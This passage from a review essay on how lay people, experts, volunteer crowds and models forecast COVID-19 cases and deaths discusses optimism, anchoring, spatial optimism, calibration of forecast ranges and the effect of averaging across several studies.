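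A low forecast in a decline might also come from misjudging the level of the whole curve. Ebersbach, Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting exponential growth and exponential decline*, tested 80 people (adults and children aged 7, 10 and 14). All age groups estimated exponential decline less accurately than exponential growth, the reverse of what earlier studies had found, mainly because their forecasts of decline implied an inaccurate starting value. They captured the curvature about equally well in both directions. Someone whose forecasts are too low from the start may not expect an unusually fast fall, and a researcher would need forecasts for at least two dates to tell whether they do.

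### Good reasons to expect a faster fall

Koo and colleagues compare people's expectations with the rate at which infections were already changing. That rate is a questionable benchmark near the peak of a wave because, in a simple epidemic model, growing immunity makes the number of people currently infected rise by a smaller percentage each week before the peak and fall by a larger percentage each week after it.

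Forecasters could look optimistic simply because they understand the shape of a wave. In a hypothetical wave with successive counts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 3,000, 2,250 and 1,125, they would be right to expect slower growth after the count rises by half, from 2,000 to 3,000, and a faster fall after it drops by a quarter, from 3,000 to 2,250.

In real waves, governments lifted restrictions and people went out more as cases fell, both of which would slow a decline. Forecasts made late in a decline are the fairest test of optimism, because by then there is little reason to expect the fall to speed up further.

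People may also expect someone to intervene. This is one possible reason why forecasts were higher for profits than for losses in Harvey and Reimers's experiment. They thought optimism was a slightly better supported explanation, because they had found the same difference in series with no trend, where there was presumably less reason to expect intervention.

The falling weeks in Study 1 point the same way. Expected restrictions can explain forecasts of slower growth, but they explain forecasts of a faster fall less well, because governments usually relax when cases drop. (Restrictions already in force can take some time to have their full effect, so the explanation doesn't fail completely.)

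Study 2 removes the news about any particular country, but its participants still read about a pandemic, which is unwelcome and which governments try to stop. A more direct test would give the same artificial wave different labels, such as infections for one group and museum visitors for another. If both groups' forecasts were equally low, optimism about the disease could not be the reason.

An experiment with forecasts of deaths suggests that optimism and anchoring may sometimes be the same thing. In *COVID-19 death toll predictions show that triggering counterfactual thinking deteriorates judgmental performance*, Seifert and Somasundaram (2025) analysed 6,731 forecasts of the daily American death toll over 377 days, from April 2020 to May 2021. The forecasters had a financial incentive to be accurate. Before forecasting, one group thought about interventions that could have changed the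 course of the death toll. This group tended to imagine better outcomes, and its forecasts were more biased than the control group's and tended to be too low. Seifert and Somasundaram suggest that the group may have anchored on something more favourable than what had happened. If so, anchoring can make forecasts too low in a decline when the anchor is an imagined good outcome rather than the last count.

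### The size of earlier waves

By the second or third wave, people could compare the current peak with an earlier one. Koo and colleagues found that the size of the present wave relative to earlier ones affected forecasts, which would not happen if people looked only at the last few counts.

It could arise from a different anchor. Harvey and Reimers point out that people might start from the long-term average of a series instead of its latest value. Suppose someone gives that average a weight of one fifth and the correct continuation four fifths. If earlier waves were small and the average is 3,000, this person would forecast 10,600 in the rising series from the table and 4,696 in the falling one, both too low. If earlier waves were much larger and the average is 15,000, the forecasts would be 13,000 and 7,096, both too high.

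So anchoring on the long-term average could produce the whole asymmetry during a large wave, again without any optimism. Under anchoring, but not optimism, the errors should reverse in a wave that is small by past standards. People could instead treat the last peak as a ceiling and expect cases to start falling as the count approaches it, which would affect forecasts mostly while cases are rising.

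Everyone who forecasts in a given week is responding to the same recent history, and forty-two weeks contain only a few waves. Comparisons between large and small waves, or between rises and declines, therefore rest on those few waves, however many people take part. Study 2 is more important than a routine replication because researchers who generate their own series can use as many waves as they like.

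### Six months and a year ahead

Koo and colleagues also studied forecasts for the next day, six months ahead and a year ahead. People generally lowered their forecasts in proportion to how far ahead they were looking, which the researchers call linear discounting. For example, someone who expected 10,000 infections tomorrow and 7,000 in six months would expect about 4,000 in a year.

Under linear discounting, people seem to assume that the pandemic will fade, then spread the improvement evenly over time. This has little to do with extrapolating the case series. Someone who extended a rising trend for six months would forecast an enormous number, and someone who expected the waves to continue would have to decide whether the forecast date fell near a peak or a trough.

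After good news such as the approval of a vaccine, the discounting could become exponential, meaning that people took off the same percentage for each half-year instead of the same number. Someone who forecast 10,000 for tomorrow and 7,000 for six months ahead would then forecast 4,900 for a year ahead.

The change may not mean that people had adopted a new way of thinking. Linear discounting gives a negative count at twelve months if someone expects infections to fall by more than half in the first six. For example, if the forecasts are 10,000 tomorrow and 4,000 in six months, the same rule gives minus 2,000 six months later. Anyone who thought vaccines would work that quickly had to make the second drop smaller than the first, which makes forecasts look more exponential. Study 1 alone also can't separate the effect of vaccine approval from other changes around that time.

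### Polish forecasts in the first weeks

Outside an experiment, people often judge where an epidemic is going without seeing a chart. Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*, surveyed 253 Polish students online from 26 to 28 March 2020. The students estimated how many people in Poland had tested positive so far and forecast the cumulative count one, two, three and four weeks later. They were told that this count meant all cases the Ministry of Health would have announced by then.

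Sobkow and colleagues randomly assigned the students to five groups. Three saw no case series, one saw a graph of the Polish total, and one saw Poland graphed alongside Spain, South Korea, Germany, Norway and Japan. The researchers expected the graphs to improve the forecasts but report no significant benefit.

The Polish total then rose in an almost straight line, by about 348 cases a day until late April. Sobkow and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each student's estimates and measured how far it was from the line for the actual counts. This makes the survey nearly useless for studying how people extrapolate, because the method discards any curve in the answers. A student who expects 50 per cent growth every week might forecast 2,000, 3,000, 4,500 and 6,750. The best straight line through those forecasts is 1,700, 3,275, 4,850 and 6,425. A student who forecast exactly that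 line would get the same score, despite expecting linear rather than exponential growth.

The score also doesn't distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low, so it can't show whether students were optimistic. And it mixes errors about the future with errors about the present, since a student who thought Poland had twice as many cases as it did would start from the wrong number. Dividing each forecast by the student's own estimate of the current total would show how much growth the student expected. Sobkow and colleagues have made their data public, so others could do this.

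Students in the survey who looked up COVID-19 statistics more often made more accurate forecasts, although the correlation was weak (0.21). Forecast accuracy was unrelated to any of the three measures of skill and confidence with numbers that the students had completed two weeks earlier. Frequent checkers may have learned how the count was moving, or may just have known the latest figure.

Less accurate students were slightly more willing to take precautions (*P* = 0.045), but only after Sobkow and colleagues adjusted for worry, perceived risk and several other measures. This result would make sense if many of these students had forecast far too many cases, but the scores do not show whether they did.

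The students also made two forecasts for Poland, one assuming that most people followed the hygiene and distancing rules and one assuming that most did not. The forecasts differed by about 2,700 cases on average, if Sobkow and colleagues used natural logarithms in their transformation. This kind of question would be useful in a study like the one by Koo and colleagues, because people who forecast a low number even when told that nobody will change their behaviour can't be allowing for expected restrictions.

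### One's own country and the world

Optimism can also mean expecting one's own country to do better than others. Psychologists call this spatial optimism and have mostly studied it with environmental threats such as pollution. In *Spatial Optimism in Individuals' Future Thinking About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Öner, Szpunar and colleagues (2025) looked for it in a survey of 3,356 people in 15 countries between April and mid-June 2020.

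Participants estimated when COVID-19 would be under control, with schools and shops open again, first around the world and then in their own country. They answered on a scale from 0 (in a few weeks) to 100 (more than a year). They also estimated what percentage of people in the world and in their country would catch the virus. Öner and colleagues grouped the countries by confirmed deaths per million people.

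| Deaths in participants' country | Time until under control, world | Time until under control, own country | Share infected, world | Share infected, own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 | 37 | 31% | 20% |
| Medium | 76 | 64 | 45% | 42% |
| High | 78 | 71 | 44% | 43% |

People expected their own country to recover sooner and have proportionally fewer infections than elsewhere, especially where there had been few deaths. The pattern remained after adjusting for age, worry, exposure to news and how badly people thought their country had been hit. People in the countries with few deaths were, if anything, slightly more worried than the rest, so complacency doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

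It is harder to call this a bias. Schools and shops can't be open worldwide while those at home are still closed, so a sensible reopening date for the world is at least as late as the one for home. Öner and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided and that people in countries with few deaths may have been reasoning from the facts. New Zealanders expected 15 per cent of their compatriots and 38 per cent of people worldwide to catch the virus, which was reasonable in a country that had largely avoided it so far.

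The question about infections is the better test, because the world figure is an average and some countries must be above it. The differences on this question were much smaller and almost disappeared in the countries with many deaths. Öner and colleagues name only Turkey and the United Kingdom as exceptions, but their figures for the United States show a significant difference in the opposite direction. Americans expected 42 per cent of people to be infected at home and 38 per cent worldwide.

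Participants gave these answers without seeing any case counts, so they weren't extrapolating a series. The question about infections didn't specify a date or whether to include undetected cases, so no later figure can show whether the answers were too low. The survey also doesn't establish whether people in badly hit countries are more realistic. In the March 2020 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, forecasts for people's own countries fell furthest short where there were the most cases, whereas Öner and colleagues found the least optimism where there were the most deaths. The two results are compatible, because a person can expect their country to do no better than the rest of the world and still underestimate how badly both will be hit.

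## Lay forecasts compared with experts, volunteer crowds and models

Lay forecasts might be poor simply because epidemics are hard to predict. Researchers can test this by comparing lay forecasts with those of experts or statistical models for the same outcomes. They have done so in a one-off survey of the public and in projects where volunteers could forecast every week. The volunteers came much closer to the accuracy of the experts and models than the survey respondents did, but the two groups differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why.

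### British deaths by the end of 2020

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 lay people in the United Kingdom, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists recruited through social media. The lay people came from two online survey panels and took a numeracy test. Everyone made four forecasts for 31 December and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer.

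| Median forecast | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The real death toll was 2.5 times the experts' median forecast, 3 times that of the most numerate lay people and 3.8 times that of all lay people. Experts had smaller errors than lay people on every question, and differences in age and gender did not explain their advantage. But they were only slightly better than the most numerate lay people at forecasting deaths. This difference was significant when Recchia and colleagues measured errors in numbers of deaths (*P* = 0.03) but not when they measured them as ratios (*P* = 0.07).

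This question asked for a long-range forecast, and participants saw no case counts to extend. The answer depended largely on whether there would be another wave and how the government would respond to it. Extending April's growth exponentially to December would have given more infections than there are people in the country. The low forecasts are therefore not evidence of exponential growth bias.

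Lay people's forecasts of deaths were also more accurate than their other answers would suggest. Their median forecast of infections was about 25 times too low and their median death rate more than three times too high, so the two errors partly cancel. Many may have counted only confirmed infections, which would produce both errors. The most numerate group's answers were roughly consistent with each other, since 25,000 deaths among 800,000 infections is 31 per 1,000, close to their median answer of 30. The same calculation for all lay people gives 80 per 1,000, twice their median answer.

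### Experts a week ahead

Experts also struggled with short-range forecasts while the epidemic was growing fastest. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports surveys of 15 to 22 infectious disease modeling researchers in each of thirteen consecutive weeks from February to May 2020. At the start of each week, they forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the week's end.

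In the first four surveys, the expert panel's median forecast was on average 51 per cent too low, about as bad as lay people's median one-week forecasts in the four-country experiment (46 to 66 per cent too low). The experts had a slightly shorter period to forecast, but early American counts also depended on how quickly testing expanded, which may have made their task harder.

Over the other nine surveys, the average error was only 2.5 per cent, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that figure. The experts had practised by then, but growth had also slowed and the data had improved, so it's unclear from the surveys how much practice helped.

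A few weeks later, practised volunteers on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, answered one of the same questions. Recchia and colleagues report that in early May the panel's median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 was 256,000, while the volunteers' median was 197,000. Both were too low, since the COVID Tracking Project counted 336,802 deaths, and the volunteers were further off.

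### A small crowd in Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected forecasts every week from October 2020 to March 2021 for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). Participants forecast weekly new cases and deaths for the next four weeks in a web application that showed earlier counts. The default forecast repeated the last count for all four weeks, with a range based on how much recent counts had varied. Participants then moved the middle of the forecast and adjusted the width of the range.

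Most of the 32 forecasters came from a disease-modelling centre at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and 17 called themselves experts, so they were hardly ordinary members of the public. A typical combined forecast averaged six people's answers.

Bosse and colleagues used the weighted interval score, which penalises forecasters both for giving wide ranges and for missing the answer. For an 80 per cent range of 800 to 1,200 cases, the penalty starts at the width of the range, 400. If the real count falls outside the range, the score adds ten times the distance from the nearer end, where ten is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range (0.2). The penalty is 400 for a count of 1,100 and 3,400 for a count of 1,500. A more cautious range of 600 to 1,600 has a penalty of 1,000 for either count. The full score combines penalties for eleven ranges with the error of the median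 forecast, and lower scores are better.

The main comparison was with a forecast that combined other research teams' models, about five in a typical week. With that combined forecast's score set at 1 and lower scores being better, the crowd scored 0.89 for cases two weeks ahead, which is slightly better, and 1.26 for deaths, which is clearly worse. The researchers' own simple model, which essentially continued the latest exponential trend, scored 1.40 for cases and 1.79 for deaths.

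Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can foresee changes that are hard to model but have little intuition for how deaths follow from earlier cases. Two weeks ahead, a model that calculated deaths from earlier reported cases did slightly better than the crowd, with a score of 1.22. The crowd did better three and four weeks ahead, when the model had to rely more on forecasts of cases.

### Around the peaks

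When German cases rose in October 2020, the crowd and the combined models both forecast too few cases. Neither predicted the November peak, and both then forecast too many. The simple exponential model overshot most. In both Germany and Poland, the crowd adjusted fastest after cases peaked. Participants may have known about the partial lockdown that began in Germany on 2 November and the stricter testing criteria that followed on 11 November.

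Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*. Forecasts were too low as cases rose in June and July 2021 and far too high in the three weeks after the peak on 17 July.

A simpler explanation for the overshoot than trend damping is that people were continuing a rise that had just ended. The largest errors in numbers of cases were in forecasts made on 19 July for the last week of the month, and on that date the latest weekly count was still the highest of the wave. Koo and colleagues found that people expect falling infections to drop even faster, but they compared forecasts with the trend already under way, so the overshoot doesn't contradict their finding. The combined models made the same errors, so the errors are not unique to human forecasters.

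### Experts and non-experts in the British tournament

The British follow-up ran for thirteen weeks from May 2021 as a public tournament, with prizes of £100, £50 and £25, a leaderboard and weekly emails about past performance. Ninety people took part, 21 of whom called themselves experts. About 17 people took part in a typical week.

Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts on both the ordinary and logarithmic scales. On the ordinary scale, forecasting half the real number gives an error fifty times as large when there are 100,000 cases as when there are 2,000, so a few weeks around a peak can determine the overall result. The two errors are about the same size on the logarithmic scale.

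The crowd did worse than the combined models on the ordinary scale but better on the logarithmic one. Its scores relative to the combined models, where lower is better, were 1.05 and 0.91 for cases two weeks ahead, and 1.06 and 0.97 for deaths. The organisers of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub had also included the crowd's forecasts in the combined models, which probably made the two look more alike than they were.

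To compare experts with non-experts, the researchers combined each group's forecasts separately. The table shows the results for forecasts two weeks ahead, with the whole crowd's score set at 1.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, ordinary scale | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Cases, logarithmic scale | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, logarithmic scale | 1.29 | 1.06 |
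| Real case counts inside the 90 per cent range | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Experts did slightly better on most measures and clearly worse on one. Even the difference in the last row is only three weeks out of thirteen. In his doctoral thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty*, Bosse (2024) concludes that the groups did not differ strongly.

Professional knowledge may still be useful despite this result. Different people took part in different weeks, and participants classified themselves as experts or non-experts. The non-experts had also chosen to enter a forecasting tournament run by epidemiologists, which they had mostly heard about through Twitter or the organisers' own contacts. They probably knew much more about the epidemic than the average member of the public whom Recchia and colleagues surveyed.

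Participants could also forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and let a model convert it into cases and deaths. This might have helped people who find compounding difficult. The resulting case forecasts were about as good as direct ones from the same people. However, participants could preview the cases their answer implied, so they may have adjusted it until the cases looked right. They could not preview deaths, and their death forecasts scored about twice as badly as those of the combined models, partly because the conversion model assumed a constant ratio of deaths to cases when the real ratio was probably changing quickly.

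Other comparisons of crowds with models are mixed too. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, found that people outperformed models for two American flu seasons but did slightly worse for an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease new to most of the affected regions. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, report that combined human forecasts often beat computational models. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), volunteers forecast American COVID-19 cases and deaths every month. Adding their forecasts to those of models sometimes improved the models' forecasts.

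### When the wave will peak

Some volunteers forecast when an epidemic would peak, which can't be done by extending a rising series along a straight line or an exponential curve. In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) used 696 forecasts that 25 Metaculus users made during the 2023/24 flu season. The users forecast the week and height of the peak in hospital admissions in ten American states.

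Four weeks before the peak, the volunteers' combined forecasts were better than those of a model that used only hospital data. They still tended to put the peak too late and too high, unlike the survey respondents, who tended to guess low. Adding the volunteers' forecasts to the model improved its projections of weekly admissions more than four weeks ahead, but made its shorter-range projections worse near the peak. The human forecasts corrected the model's tendency to greatly overestimate how many people could still fall ill.

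McAndrew and colleagues report that they had earlier found a similar benefit with simulated flu data, where a model that also used people's forecasts of the peak could outperform one that used the data alone. Because the outbreaks were simulated, people couldn't look up news about them and must have contributed something else, perhaps their knowledge of how flu seasons usually develop. The result doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate on their own.

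Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, analysed 401 forecasts that 39 Metaculus users made of when the Omicron wave would peak in Virginia. Users moved the predicted peak earlier while cases were growing fastest and later when growth slowed. Orr suggests they understood that a fast-spreading disease runs out of people to infect sooner.

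That is a sophisticated way to think about an epidemic, and very different from doubling the last count. But the evidence comes from one wave in one state, and two smoothed curves can easily move in opposite directions by chance over six weeks. Participants may also have read about places where Omicron had already peaked.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A well-calibrated forecaster's 75 per cent ranges contain the answer about 75 per cent of the time. Most of the forecasters were overconfident, meaning their ranges contained it less often.

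| Forecasters | Outcome forecast | Stated chance | Share of ranges containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lay people (Recchia and colleagues) | UK deaths in 2020 | 75% | 10% |
| Most numerate lay people (Recchia and colleagues) | UK deaths in 2020 | 75% | 16% |
| Experts (Recchia and colleagues) | UK deaths in 2020 | 75% | 36% |
| Crowd, Germany and Poland | Cases two weeks ahead | 90% | 55% |
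| Crowd, Germany and Poland | Cases four weeks ahead | 90% | 38% |
| Crowd, UK | Cases two weeks ahead | 90% | 69% |
| Expert panel (McAndrew and Reich) | US cases at the end of the week | 90% | 100% (13 of 13) |

The first three rows concern a single event, so a bad autumn that surprised everyone would make most ranges miss together, even if the same people were well calibrated over many epidemics. Bad luck doesn't fully explain the lay misses, though, because lay ranges did almost as badly on the death rate, which depends much less on a second wave. Only 20 per cent of them contained the British rate, compared with 57 per cent of the experts' ranges. Recchia and colleagues also asked for a single best guess before the range, which tends to keep ranges close to that guess.

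The weekly crowds made many separate forecasts, so their figures are better evidence of overconfidence. In Germany and Poland, participants set narrower ranges than the defaults on the screen and barely widened them for later weeks. They would have been better calibrated if they had kept or widened the default ranges. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) also reports that experts gave narrower ranges than a simple computational model.

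The expert panel's perfect record depends partly on how McAndrew and Reich combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities, so the combined range widens when people disagree. If one person's range is 500 to 700 cases and another's is 1,300 to 1,500, this method gives a range from roughly 500 to 1,500. The German and Polish study averaged the ends of the ranges instead, which in this example would give 900 to 1,100, as narrow as each person's own range.

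The individual experts were much less cautious than the panel. Recchia and colleagues note that in one March survey, 15 of the 18 modellers gave a highest possible count for 29 March that was below the real count.

### What averaging can fix

Averaging several people's forecasts cancels some of their errors. Suppose everyone's forecast is too low by the same amount *b*, plus an independent personal error with a standard deviation of *s*. The expected squared error of an average of *n* forecasts is then

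*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If *b* is 300 cases and *s* is 400, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 500 for one person, 342 for six people and 300 for two thousand. Averaging more forecasts cannot remove the 300-case error that everyone shares. Most of the reduction comes from the first few people, which helps explain how a crowd of six could compete with a combination of models.

Results from expert panels fit this account. McAndrew and Reich found that the experts' combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any one expert's, although it was rarely the best on a particular question. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) asked 15 Ebola experts how likely case numbers in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo were to reach certain levels in the next month. Overall, no expert beat the average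 of all the experts' forecasts, which did about as well as two models.

The average forecast kept the errors that the experts shared. Twelve of the 15 experts overestimated the chance that an area would have at least two cases and underestimated the chance that it would have at least 20. For January 2020, the experts gave the town of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, but it had 22.

Averaging can't explain why volunteers did better than survey respondents, because the survey results are also medians or means of hundreds of people's forecasts and are still far too low.

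### Other reasons volunteers might do better

People who volunteer to forecast an epidemic are probably better informed and more comfortable with numbers than the general public. Numeracy alone doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate, since the most numerate lay people in the British survey had only slightly more accurate forecasts of deaths than the rest. None of the studies can measure the overall effect of self-selection. To do that, researchers would have to invite a random sample of the public to forecast every week and keep them from dropping out.

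Practice and feedback probably explain less than one might expect. In both the German and Polish study and the British one, the typical participant submitted forecasts only once, so most had no chance to learn. But a few regulars made a large share of the forecasts. In the German and Polish study, two of the researchers took part in all 21 weeks and made more than a quarter of the roughly 150 weekly submissions. The researchers can't tell whether regulars were good because they had practised or kept going because they were good. Banerjee and Majumdar tested feedback in a randomised experiment, and Fansher and colleagues found at most a small gain from forecasting twice.

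The default forecast already on the screen could have helped participants by giving them a sensible starting point and preventing absurd answers, or harmed their forecasts by encouraging them to anchor on the last value. Every participant who forecast cases directly saw the same kind of default, so there is no comparison group. Those who forecast the reproduction number started from a model's estimate instead, but their task also differed in other ways. Bosse and colleagues say the effect of defaults needs more research.

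The effect of outside information is equally hard to isolate. Participants could read the news, look at hospital data and consult other people's models, so some of the "human" forecasts may have been adjusted model forecasts. The crowd's quick response to the German lockdown suggests that news helped, but nobody recorded what participants had read.

The volunteers may also have had an easier task. Most one-off experiments used counts from the spring of 2020, when cases could multiply several times in a week and nobody had seen a COVID-19 wave end. By the time the weekly crowds started forecasting, growth was generally slower and people had months of earlier counts to look at. The same group's accuracy can change considerably within weeks, as the expert panel's improvement during the spring of 2020 shows.

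A tournament could separate some of these causes with little extra effort. Organisers could randomly give newcomers either the usual default or a blank chart, and send scores to only half of them. They could also ask everyone to continue a few unlabelled series from March 2020. If the volunteers' forecasts for those series were as low as other people's, something other than a better grasp of exponential growth would have to explain their success with current cases.
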